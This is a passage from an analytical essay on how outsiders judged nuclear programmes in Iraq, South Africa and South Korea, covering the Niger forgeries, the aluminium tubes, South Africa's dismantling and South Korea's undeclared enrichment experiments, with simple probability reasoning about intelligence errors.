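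Exposing the forgery took no nuclear expertise. Baute needed only hours and a few Google searches, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). The Agency also compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with those of real correspondence from Niger's government. The document describing the agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. CNN (2003) reported that a letter dated October 2000 was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a man who had left office as foreign minister many years earlier.

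US agencies could have done all this months earlier. An Italian journalist gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might not be genuine. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and kept repeating the claim to policymakers without mentioning the bureau's doubts. After the IAEA exposed the papers, the CIA concluded that the original reports, which had looked like separate evidence, had depended on the same forgeries.

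The check worked because the forger was careless and because Niger supplied genuine letters for comparison. In the case of the alleged studies documentation, Iran held the best papers for comparison and had no wish to authenticate the collection. The Agency concluded from the Niger forgeries only that "these specific allegations" were unfounded, since Iraq could still have approached another seller. The Iraq Survey Group later found evidence of only one offer of uranium since 1991, from a Ugandan businessman. Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned him down, citing sanctions.

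### What the inquiries concluded

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined since. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. But several senior Iraqis said they had assumed he would do so once sanctions ended. He had also kept the scientists together and raised their pay in the late 1990s. US agencies were right to suspect that he still wanted a nuclear weapon, but wrong to infer that he was working on one.

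According to the WMD Commission, the group concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes, and it found no evidence of a centrifuge designed around tubes of this size. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme thought such a machine would have been impractical. David Kay, the search's first leader, had publicly linked the tubes to a nuclear programme in September 2002. He said little about them when he presented interim findings a year later, as Albright (2003) pointed out.

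The rocket explanation did not easily account for Iraq's continued attempts to buy such precise tubes abroad. Iraq's factory had often used tubes that fell short of the strict limits, and just before the war it was accepting lower-quality ones made in Iraq. The group attributed the attempts mostly to office politics. The head of military industry made unreasonable demands, and engineers who feared the blame for inaccurate rockets tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. An explanation with a few odd details can still be true, because real projects are often this untidy. This one sounds like an excuse, though, and an analyst who heard it from Iraqi officials in 2002 might well have dismissed it.

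The commission criticised the reasoning more than the conclusion. It accepted that Iraq's history made a hidden programme a sensible hypothesis, but found that the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts came to require proof that Iraq did *not* have such weapons. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements, although an Energy Department analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The department had rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme but still accepted the estimate's conclusion, based on other evidence that the commission considered very thin.

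### Missing evidence read as concealment

In 1990 the agencies had seen no coordinated programme and concluded that there probably wasn't one. They were wrong, and they later overcorrected. By 2002 some analysts attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things, and treated evidence that its aluminium tubes were for rockets as part of the deception. The commission wrote that their theory "almost could not be disproved".

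The mistake is easy to show with a rule of probability. Let H be the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges, and E the event that Iraq produces convincing records of a rocket project:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

An analyst's belief before seeing the evidence has to equal the average of what he would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that Iraq has a weapons programme, and that Iraq is as likely to produce the records as not. If the records would raise his estimate to 70%, because he would take them for a cover story, then a failure to produce them must lower it to 50%. He can't let both results raise it. In practice, analysts would also have found a failure to produce records suspicious, so to be consistent they had to count good records in Iraq's favour.

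An empty search is weaker evidence against a weapons programme when the state may be hiding one. Iraq had hidden a programme in 1991 and lied about it for years, so analysts had to allow for concealment. But even if a state could hide a programme perfectly, an empty search would only be uninformative. It takes separate evidence of hiding, such as the demolitions at Iran's undeclared sites, to make a programme more likely.

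### Was it a reasonable mistake?

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a book, summarized in the Saltzman Institute's *Why Intelligence Fails*, comparing the Iraq estimate with the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the shah of Iran. He argued that the analysts' conclusion about Iraq was wrong but not unreasonable. Saddam had built such weapons before and deceived inspectors about them, and his behaviour seemed to make more sense if he still had something to hide. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. He still criticized how they read the details, writing that what people saw was "strongly influenced by their expectations and needs", as quoted in Shepherd Express' *Why Intelligence Fails*.

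Other countries' intelligence services, like America's, thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work, so even a well-placed spy might have reported that it continued. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the only US agency to reject the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but found the evidence inadequate to show that he had restarted a full programme.

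Iraq's past could justify continued suspicion, but it is a weaker defence of the *change* in the agencies' judgement. In December 2000 they already knew about the deceptions of 1991 and still saw no major steps towards a new programme. The biggest change after that was the order for tubes. Iraq would have needed rockets whether or not it had a secret nuclear programme, so an order for rocket tubes was about equally likely either way. Even given Iraq's history, the order was not "compelling evidence" and should have left the odds of a programme roughly where they were.

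Jervis's argument also fits October 2002 better than March 2003. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst began with a 50% chance that Iraq had restarted its programme, and thought inspectors had a 40% chance of missing a restarted programme in three months of searching. When the inspectors found nothing, the analyst should have lowered the 50% to about 29%. Someone who thought inspectors would almost certainly miss it should have lowered their estimate much less. By March 2003 the inspectors had also explained the tubes and exposed the Niger papers. By March 2005 CIA analysts had come to agree that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

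## South Africa: explosives for mining that became weapons

South Africa's government built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then told the Agency about them, so outsiders can compare what they inferred at the time with a fairly full account. In Iraq, by contrast, investigators learned what had been done by searching the country after it had lost a war. According to some South African officials, their country's work began with a civil purpose, which changed as the work continued.

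In the 1960s the United States was developing nuclear explosives for peaceful uses under its Plowshare programme. South Africa had a large mining industry and plenty of uranium, and in 1969 a committee of its Atomic Energy Board began to study the economics and engineering of such explosives. In March 1971 the minister of mining allowed the board to start secret research on making them, according to the IAEA's report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The board's staff tested a scale model in May 1974. That year the prime minister, John Vorster, approved developing an explosive and a site for testing it underground. By mid-1977 the board had finished a device except for its uranium core, and had dug two test shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. It built a smaller device in 1978 and fitted it with uranium in November 1979.

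By then the aim was deterrence. The apartheid government was increasingly isolated and feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, particularly the Cuban troops who had been arriving in Angola since 1975. Stumpf (1995), who headed the board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, described a three-phase strategy that the government approved in April 1978. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it could make nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider privately telling the United States or other powers about this capability, hoping they would step in. If they did not, it would consider announcing the weapons or setting one off underground.

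An underground test of this kind would have looked much like a test of a mining explosive. Stumpf says the 1978 device was meant for rapid deployment to the test site. A mining engineer would have little need for that speed, but an inspector would have had to know about the requirement to tell the two kinds of test apart.

The work itself changed more in 1979, when the government put Armscor, the state arms company, in charge of building the devices. Armscor kept the board's basic nuclear design but wanted weapons that an aircraft could carry, and it completed a first prototype in 1982. An outsider who saw this work would have had good evidence of a military purpose. But Armscor's factory was a nondescript building deep inside a vehicle-testing site, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994) describes it as essentially invisible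 to foreign intelligence.

### When the purpose changed

People who ran or later investigated the programme disagree about when it became military. F. W. de Klerk, the president who disclosed it, said the government decided on a deterrent "as early as 1974" (de Klerk, 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). A 1983 US intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* put the start in 1973.

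| Source | When the purpose became military | How well placed the source was |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence report | 1973 | Unclear, because the published version omits the evidence |
| De Klerk | 1974 | Became president in 1989, long after the decision |
| J. W. de Villiers | 1974 | Widely believed to have run the project in the 1970s |
| The IAEA | 1974 | Saw official documents and interviewed staff in 1993 |
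| Stumpf | About 1977 | Later headed the organization that did the early work |
| Armscor | 1978 | Took over in 1979, and thought a credible weapon had to be deliverable |

De Villiers's account probably deserves the most weight, because he was there and the earlier date does not make the scientists he led look better. However, *The ANC and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes Vorster's approval in 1974 as covering a single peaceful explosive. These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since an order to develop an explosive and a test site would serve mining and military purposes equally well, and the people who received it may have understood it differently.

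Some people doubt that the mining purpose was ever sincere. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, puts "peaceful" in quotation marks and treats the mining story as something South Africans "now claim". The project was secret from the start. Stumpf attributes the secrecy to the sensitivity of uranium enrichment and to growing opposition to peaceful nuclear explosions. But he says this opposition became very clear only after India's test in 1974, so it does little to explain secrecy in 1971. Neither Stumpf nor the Agency names a mine or a construction project that the explosives were for.

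However, the United States was openly promoting the same idea, and the 1969 committee looked at the economics. According to de Villiers, only three engineers worked on the first design studies, which suggests curiosity more than a decision to arm. This evidence seems to fit best with a program that began with a genuine interest in mining and had become at least partly military by 1974. Governments can also have several motives at once. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001), which draws on dozens of interviews with policymakers, examines organizational politics as well as security.

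If the mining purpose was sincere, an inspector who judged the project peaceful in 1971 would have been right, and would have been wrong a few years later without having missed anything in the laboratory. A judgement about purpose therefore loses value with time. If *h* is the chance each year of a change that outsiders can't see, then:

P(still peaceful after n years) = P(peaceful at the start) × (1 − h)ⁿ

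An inspector who starts out 90% sure that a project is peaceful, and who thinks *h* is 10%, should be only about 53% sure after five years. (The 90% and 10% are made up.) The inspector could improve this estimate by watching the country's political situation as well as its laboratories. The Cuban troops in Angola and South Africa's growing isolation were public knowledge, and both gave the government a stronger motive to turn an explosive into a weapon.

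### What other governments saw in the Kalahari

Foreign governments had two main clues. The first was the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, next to the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. South Africa announced the plant in 1970 as a commercial venture. Many outsiders were suspicious of its purpose, but they did not know when it began producing highly enriched uranium or how much it made. The plant also had a civil use, supplying fuel for a research reactor after the United States stopped deliveries.

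The second was the test site at Vastrap. Soviet intelligence detected preparations there in early August 1977 and alerted the United States, which soon confirmed that the site existed. A US official told the Washington Post that the government was "99 percent certain" the site was for an atomic test. France warned of grave consequences, implying that it might cancel the sale of two power reactors. South Africa abandoned the site that month.

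The governments correctly identified the site's purpose but were probably mistaken about what was planned there that August. South African officials later said they had planned a rehearsal, using a device without a core of highly enriched uranium. The enrichment plant's history supports their account, since it produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and did not have enough for a device until the second half of 1979. The Institute for Science and International Security found the explanation plausible.

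Pabian writes that the discovery removed most, if not all, doubts about South Africa's intentions. It was strong evidence that South Africa meant to set off a nuclear explosion but very little evidence of why, because a mining explosive needs a test shaft as much as a weapon does. The difference may not have mattered much to other governments, for the same reason that Article II of the NPT bans both kinds of device.

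The reaction may have helped to make the programme military. The United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo that November, and the institute suggests that the Kalahari episode may have prompted the shift that Stumpf dates to 1977. Stumpf argued that isolation eventually drove South Africa towards the bomb, although he represented an organization that the sanctions had hurt. If de Villiers is right about 1974, the pressure came too late to have caused the change, but it may have made the government more determined.

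Britain, the United States and France also urged South Africa to join the NPT, and Britain stressed the need for inspection of the pilot enrichment plant, according to a confidential British note published by an online archive as *Pages 22-23 from FCO 452131* (2023). These steps would have been more useful than an empty test site. South Africa said it was willing to discuss joining, but it joined only 14 years later, after the plant had made the uranium for all of South Africa's weapons.

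Another clue remained ambiguous for much longer. In September 1979 a US satellite reportedly detected what looked like a small nuclear explosion off South Africa's coast. Stumpf denied that South Africa was involved, pointing out that no South African measuring station had found fallout and that the first device did not receive its uranium until November. The Agency's chronology matches his account of the device. This makes a South African test unlikely, but it does not explain what the satellite detected.

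### A secret dismantling

De Klerk became president in September 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He decided the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations, and on 26 February 1990 he ordered officials to dismantle them. Workers melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, and the last of it arrived on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT on 10 July, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September.

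The government told nobody what it had dismantled. Stumpf argued that it had no duty to, because the NPT's obligations apply only from the date a state joins. Officials also feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Armscor removed walls and broke up a concrete floor at its factory so that it could plausibly deny the programme. South Africa's case shows that a state that has really given up its weapons may still go to such trouble, which was in question when Iran cleared its sites after 2003.

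The Agency's inspectors arrived in November 1991 and soon suspected a past weapons programme, because South Africa had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. They asked to see two undeclared sites. At Vastrap they found a metal shed, which South African officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. In fact, Armscor had built it over one of the test shafts in the late 1980s to hide its checks that the shaft was still usable. At Pelindaba the inspectors visited Building 5000, which Western intelligence had told them about. Officials called it a disused general-purpose research facility and did not mention that the board had tested the core of its first device there.

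The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "no evidence" that South Africa's lists of facilities and nuclear material were incomplete. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used Vastrap to test nuclear explosives. Both statements were accurate, since the weapons no longer existed and nobody had ever tested one. But a reader could easily have concluded that South Africa had never had a weapons programme. The inspectors had visited two of the programme's most important sites and left with innocent explanations.

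### Checking the confession

De Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had planned seven devices and completed six. He said allegations of hidden uranium were harming the country's commercial nuclear work. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a daily intelligence brief, described the speech as an attempt to end international and domestic scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported that the African National Congress, the main black opposition group, would not believe the government's "hands are clean" without full disclosure.

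It had reason to be wary, because on 17 March de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before the speech. Keeping weapon designs would have been dangerous, particularly before a change of government. But destroying the documents also removed evidence that could have confirmed or contradicted the official account.

The Agency mainly needed to know whether South Africa had kept any highly enriched uranium. Since 1991, its team had been comparing the uranium-235 that went into the pilot plant with what came out, and in 1992 the two figures did not match. Much of the difficulty came from the depleted uranium, which filled more than 270 cylinders. It contained far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did, but the plant's managers had thought it nearly worthless and had not measured it carefully. If the cylinders had held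 1,000 kg of uranium-235, for instance, a 3% measurement error would have been 30 kg, more than a significant quantity.

The team therefore also asked how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. Inspectors went through many thousands of operating records, including records of the plant's electricity use, shutdowns and technical problems. A forger would have had to make the records agree with one another and with the uranium itself. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. By September 1993 the Agency had greatly reduced the discrepancy and judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output matched what South Africa had declared.

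After the speech the team could check the weapons as well. It interviewed the main staff, audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium to and from Armscor, and compared the identification numbers on surviving parts with the log books for each device. South Africa let it into every site it asked to see, including some that were not on the official list. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete. The findings were consistent with six completed devices and an unfinished seventh. (Only five of the six were usable as weapons, since the first was for demonstration.)

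Some gaps remained in the 1993 account:

- The uranium-235 balance still showed an apparent discrepancy at a second, larger enrichment plant. The Agency had given this lower priority, presumably because the plant was designed to make low-enriched uranium, which is no use in a weapon without further enrichment. A later IAEA statement said that work on it was continuing.
- South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices. The Agency saw no sign that substantial amounts were missing.
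- No records showed how workers had dismantled the non-nuclear parts of the demonstration device.

None of these gaps suggests a hidden bomb, but the Agency could not prove that every gram was accounted for. It could say only that the surviving evidence was consistent with South Africa's story.

South Africa's cooperation settled questions that years of satellite images and intelligence had not, such as how many weapons it had built and where the uranium went. Access alone had not been enough, because inspectors already had it in 1992 but had no account of the programme to check. Iran likewise let inspectors into disputed places in 2015 while denying that it had had a coordinated weapons programme. South Africa also had unusually strong reasons to want to be believed, so its example is of little help in getting the truth from a government that wants to keep the option of building weapons.

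Kelley was the only member of the Agency's team cleared to examine the weapon designs. His *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) confirms that the team found South Africa's declarations correct, but says the Agency later lost most of the evidence for that finding. The Agency had kept the team's notes and photographs locked up in Vienna and shared them with no government. By 2004 almost none could be found. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. The first lesson in Kelley's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. Yet the Agency's own team had recommended in 1993 that South Africa destroy its remaining archive after three months, so there is little evidence left to check the findings against.

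## South Korea: weapons-relevant experiments judged not to be a programme

In 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium and tried to separate plutonium without telling the Agency. The government said none of this was for a weapon, and in 2008 the Agency concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Outsiders have much less information for checking that conclusion than they have in the case of South Africa, which admitted to building nuclear weapons.

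The Additional Protocol took effect in South Korea in February 2004. The government admitted the plutonium experiment in March. On 23 August, in its first declaration under the protocol, it disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium with lasers, and said it had learned of this only in June. Inspections that autumn revealed more. ElBaradei gave the Board the details in November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

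| Undeclared work | Dates | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide | A very small quantity, barely enriched |
| Plutonium separation | 1981–1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, irradiated in a research reactor | 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, of which South Korea expected less than 40 mg to be in the final solution |
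| Uranium metal production | 1980s | Natural uranium compounds | About 154 kg of metal |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg, enriched to 10.2% on average and 77% at most |

### The percentage and the quantity

Enrichment to 77% is far beyond what a power station needs, and uranium at that level could in theory be used in a weapon. Albright said at the time that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons". KAERI's president, Chang In-soon, made the figure look worse by denying it. According to Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, Chang told The Washington Post on 8 September that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average. The government had given the Agency the 77% figure two weeks earlier.

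The quantity was much less alarming. The uranium-235 in the product weighed about a fiftieth of a gram, and the Agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg:

0.2 g × 0.102 = 0.0204 g

25,000 g ÷ 0.0204 g ≈ 1.2 million

The scientists would have had to repeat the whole series of experiments more than a million times to make one significant quantity, and the product's average enrichment would still have been only about 10%.

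The 77% peak is also weaker evidence of intent than it would be at a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges reach such levels only when uranium passes through a planned series of many machines. Laser enrichment separates one isotope directly, so a small experiment can produce a few highly enriched specks without anyone aiming for them. The Agency modelled the equipment South Korea described, and the results were consistent with the enrichment levels South Korea had reported.

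However, the first experiments in a weapons programme would also be small. Wolfsthal argued in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council* (2004) that the experiments, taken together, had given South Korean scientists the experience to make material for a weapon if the government ever asked for it. The tiny quantities show that South Korea was not building a stockpile, but they don't rule out that someone wanted to learn how to make weapons material.

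The choice of lasers did not settle whether South Korea wanted weapons. Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute argued that laser enrichment had no commercial use, so any country pursuing it must want it for military purposes, according to POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004). But KAERI was using the same technique to separate isotopes of non-nuclear materials such as gadolinium and thallium, and it later reused some of the dismantled equipment for its non-nuclear work. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz, 2004) found that the country's laser research had been aimed at industrial, medical and civilian nuclear uses. These uses explain why KAERI had the lasers, but they don't explain why someone used them on uranium.

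### Scientists acting on their own

The government said all the experiments had taken place without its "knowledge or authorization". Chang said the scientists had enriched the uranium only "to satisfy their curiosity" (Brooke, 2004, *History Of South Korea's Atom Bomb Program Discussed*). South Korea gave the same explanation for the plutonium experiment.

By South Korea's own account, Chang's institute assigned about 14 scientists to the laser work and its president authorized it. South Korea claimed that nobody above the institute's president knew. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* reports that a diplomat in Vienna doubted this because of the number of government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive the Agency.

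The scientists had a plausible motive unrelated to weapons. Kang Jung-min, a nuclear policy analyst in Seoul, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* that many of the country's nuclear researchers wanted to experiment with enrichment and reprocessing. They resented needing American approval when Japan faced looser restrictions. A laboratory director might well have approved a small experiment and kept quiet about it.

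Inspectors made three trips between late August and early November to check South Korea's account. They interviewed scientists, examined records, visited the makers of the laser components and sealed the main equipment. From samples, they confirmed the average enrichment of about 10% and found that the plutonium experiment could not have taken place after 1982. They could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. They also found depleted uranium in material that had supposedly come from a South Korean coal mine, although uranium from a mine should be natural.

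These checks made South Korea's description of the experiments fairly credible, but samples cannot show who approved the experiments. In November 2004 the IAEA said it would investigate authorization further, but it never published what it found. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) says the reasoning behind the IAEA's 2008 conclusion is in an appendix that is not public. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department in 2004, before Heinonen.

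Even a definite answer would not have settled what the experiments were for. A government can know about civilian research and deny it out of embarrassment. South Korea had reason to be embarrassed, because it had agreed with North Korea in 1991 that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. Scientists can also start weapons research before their leaders approve it. According to *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), a physicist at the South Korean defence ministry's research agency began working on a bomb design in 1972, more than two years before the president authorized the work.

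### How voluntary was the disclosure?

South Korea's supporters gave it credit for coming forward. It did volunteer the laser enrichment, but only after years of denials and refusals:

- In 1997 inspectors took samples at a research reactor in Seoul and found two particles containing plutonium that did not fit anything South Korea had declared. When the Agency asked about them in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. It admitted the experiment in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first.
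- The Agency asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It let inspectors in during March 2004 but did not allow them to take samples, and it still maintained that the laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.
- It disclosed the chemical enrichment only after the Agency asked about it, and some of the uranium metal production only after inspectors had begun checking.

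A South Korean official told Kerr that the country did not have to allow the earlier visits because the protocol was not yet in force. This was correct, but it does not excuse the false statement about nuclear material. If KAERI's scientists had kept their secret from the government, the officials who made that statement may have believed it.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that sampling had forced the disclosure, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004). This seems largely right. By August 2004 South Korea had to expect that inspectors would soon take samples at the laser centre. Suppose that, with little risk of discovery, 60% of states with nothing worse to hide would own up to such an experiment, and 20% of states with a weapons programme would. Owning up would then be three times more likely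 from the first kind of state. If discovery seemed close, the figures might be 90% and 80%, and owning up would hardly distinguish them. (All four figures are invented.)

South Korea's later conduct is better evidence. Inspectors got access to people, places and equipment within weeks, whereas they waited more than three years to enter the building at Parchin. A state hiding a larger programme would have taken a considerable risk by letting inspectors question its scientists and trace the uranium to its source.

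### The weapons programme of the 1970s

South Korea had tried to build nuclear weapons before. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the United States would keep defending the country, particularly after it decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 troops. In December 1974 he authorized work on a nuclear weapon design. The defence ministry's research agency ran the effort, called Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. By the mid-1970s, about 50 people were working on the nuclear warhead and more than 250 on the missile.

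Meanwhile the government was negotiating to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. When the US ambassador asked South Korea to cancel the purchase in September 1975, the acting foreign minister replied that the plant was strictly for "study and research purposes", according to Burr (2017) in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. The next month South Korea's ambassador in Washington said the plant was too small to make material for weapons. A US official answered that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year, enough for about three early atomic bombs, and the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating". South Korea dropped the purchase in January 1976. Park suspended the weapons project that December, after the United States had threatened the alliance.

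This history makes the 2004 explanation harder to accept, because South Korean officials had already used research as cover for a weapons programme. The CIA also reported in 1978, after the project had stopped, that South Korean nuclear researchers believed some work should continue to keep the weapons option open. The chemical enrichment began the following year and the plutonium experiment in 1981, so it is reasonable to suspect that both were hedging. Hedging is a weaker explanation for the laser enrichment, which took place 23 years after Park suspended the project.

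The same history shows what a South Korean weapons programme looked like. Project 890 had military managers, a warhead team, a missile to carry the warhead and a plan to obtain plutonium in useful amounts. The French plant could have made almost 30,000 times as much plutonium in a year as the 1981 experiment did. Nobody has publicly connected the later experiments to anything similar, and Goldschmidt wrote that there was no indication of military involvement. But the Agency's published report covers only nuclear material and does not mention a search for warhead work, so the absence of such links is weaker evidence than it would be after a thorough search.

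### Serious concern, but no finding

In a chair's statement agreed on 26 November 2004, the Board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance, a finding that would have required it, under the Agency's statute, to report the country to the Security Council.

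South Korea had lobbied hard against a referral. According to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report and threatened to undermine his re-election. Goldschmidt thought the Board's decision was at least partly political. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and a referral would have been embarrassing when the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much more severe violations.

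The Agency kept inspecting and interviewing for more than three years. In June 2008 it reported finding "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*.

### Was an ally treated more gently than Iran?

In the Global Issues article, Porter made the fullest case that the Agency treated South Korea more leniently than Iran. Both countries had secretly converted and enriched uranium and experimented with plutonium, and both had misled inspectors. South Korea had enriched uranium to a far higher level than Iran, about four times as high according to *S. Korea Nuclear Project Detailed* (Linzer, 2004). Yet the Agency kept investigating Iran, while South Korea escaped without, in Porter's words, "even a slap on the wrist".

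Porter overstated some of this. He wrote that ElBaradei's report gave no hint that anyone needed to find out who had authorized the enrichment, but the report immediately followed South Korea's answer with a promise of further investigation. The Board also did not always treat Iran harshly. In November 2003 it declined to report Iran to the Security Council, mainly because Iran had just agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol.

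Some US officials were prepared to send South Korea's case to the Security Council as a precedent for Iran's, according to a Washington Post report that Porter cites. But on 10 September 2004, two months before the Agency reported, a State Department spokesman said that the United States did not regard the experiments as "nuclear weapons activities".

At a press briefing on 25 November (IAEA, 2004), ElBaradei said he expected the work in Iran to take longer than in South Korea because Iran's programme had gone undeclared for many years. In South Korea, he said, the amounts were not significant and the experiments had not continued. Defenders of the different treatment also point to South Korea's candour and the lack of a military connection.

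| Claimed difference | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Duration | Weak. South Korea's failures ran from 1982 to 2000, and Iran's also spanned about two decades. But South Korea's were separate experiments, while Iran had a continuing enrichment programme. |
| Quantity of material | Not borne out for uranium metal. South Korea secretly made about 154 kg, while Iran used about 30 kg in undeclared experiments. Iran used more of some other uranium compounds. |
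| Size of the programme | Borne out. Iran was building a large enrichment plant, and South Korea had a laboratory experiment that it had dismantled. |
| Candour | Borne out only from August 2004. Before that, South Korea had denied or concealed both main experiments. |
| Military involvement | Borne out. Iran had admitted that organizations linked to its defence ministry had helped with some of its nuclear work. |

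The evidence of military involvement in Iran became much stronger after the Board had decided the South Korean case in 2004. US officials first showed the Agency the alleged studies documentation in July 2005, so it can help justify how the Board treated Iran later but not how it treated South Korea.

Together, these differences are a good reason to have worried more about Iran's intentions, but a poor reason not to find South Korea in non-compliance. A state breaches its safeguards agreement by failing to report nuclear material, whatever it wanted the material for and, as Wolfsthal pointed out, even if its government knew nothing. The Board seems to have let its view of South Korea's intentions decide whether South Korea had broken the rules.

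The Board could have treated South Korea as it had treated Libya. In March 2004 it found Libya in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending Libya for correcting the breach. Goldschmidt proposed doing the same with South Korea, even after the Agency had cleared it. He thought the Board's 2004 decision not to find South Korea in non-compliance had already done some damage. In February 2005 ElBaradei reported that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, and the Board again made no finding, probably in part because of its decision on South Korea.

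## Which indicators separated weapons programmes from other work

In all four countries outsiders had to judge what nuclear work was for, and later evidence confirmed or contradicted some of their judgements.

| Judgement | Main evidence | What emerged later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990: US agencies expected no weapon until the late 1990s | No sign of a coordinated programme | A large secret programme and a crash effort to make one weapon | Missed a programme |
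| Iraq, 2002: most US agencies thought it was rebuilding its programme | Aluminium tubes, hidden buyers, past deception | No programme since 1991, and tubes that were most likely for rockets | False alarm |
| Iraq, March 2003: the Agency found no sign of a revived programme | Inspections, records of the rocket project | The Iraq Survey Group agreed | None |
| South Africa, 1977: foreign governments thought it was preparing a nuclear test | Preparations in the Kalahari | A real test site, but probably only a rehearsal that August | Right about the site, probably wrong about the event |
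| South Africa, 1992: the Agency had no evidence that declarations were incomplete | Site visits, records, officials' explanations | Six weapons, built and dismantled before inspectors came | Accurate wording, but missed a past programme |
| South Korea, 1975: US officials doubted that a French plant was only for research | The plant's capacity | A weapons project authorized in 1974 | None |
| South Korea, 2008: the Agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use | Samples, interviews, tiny quantities | Nothing that contradicts it | Unknown |
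| Iran, 2007: US agencies judged that weapons work had halted in 2003 | Secret intelligence | The Agency agreed about the coordinated work, but critics think smaller efforts continued | None established |
| Iran, 2015: the Agency found coordinated work before 2004 but no secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared | Other governments' documents, inspections, Iran's answers | Uranium particles and, according to the Agency, a secret pilot plant | Right about the organization, too mild about the uranium |
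| Iran, 2025: US agencies judged that Khamenei had not authorized a weapon | Secret intelligence | Nothing public that settles it | Unknown |

Iraq in 2002 is the best-known mistake, but it is the only false alarm in the table. Outsiders missed two programmes, an earlier one in Iraq and one in South Africa. They had little access to the secret sites in Iraq, but inspectors had visited two of the relevant sites in South Africa.

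### Base rates and likelihood ratios

To estimate how likely it is that a state has a weapons programme, an analyst needs both an indicator's likelihood ratio and a base rate, meaning how common weapons programmes are among comparable states.

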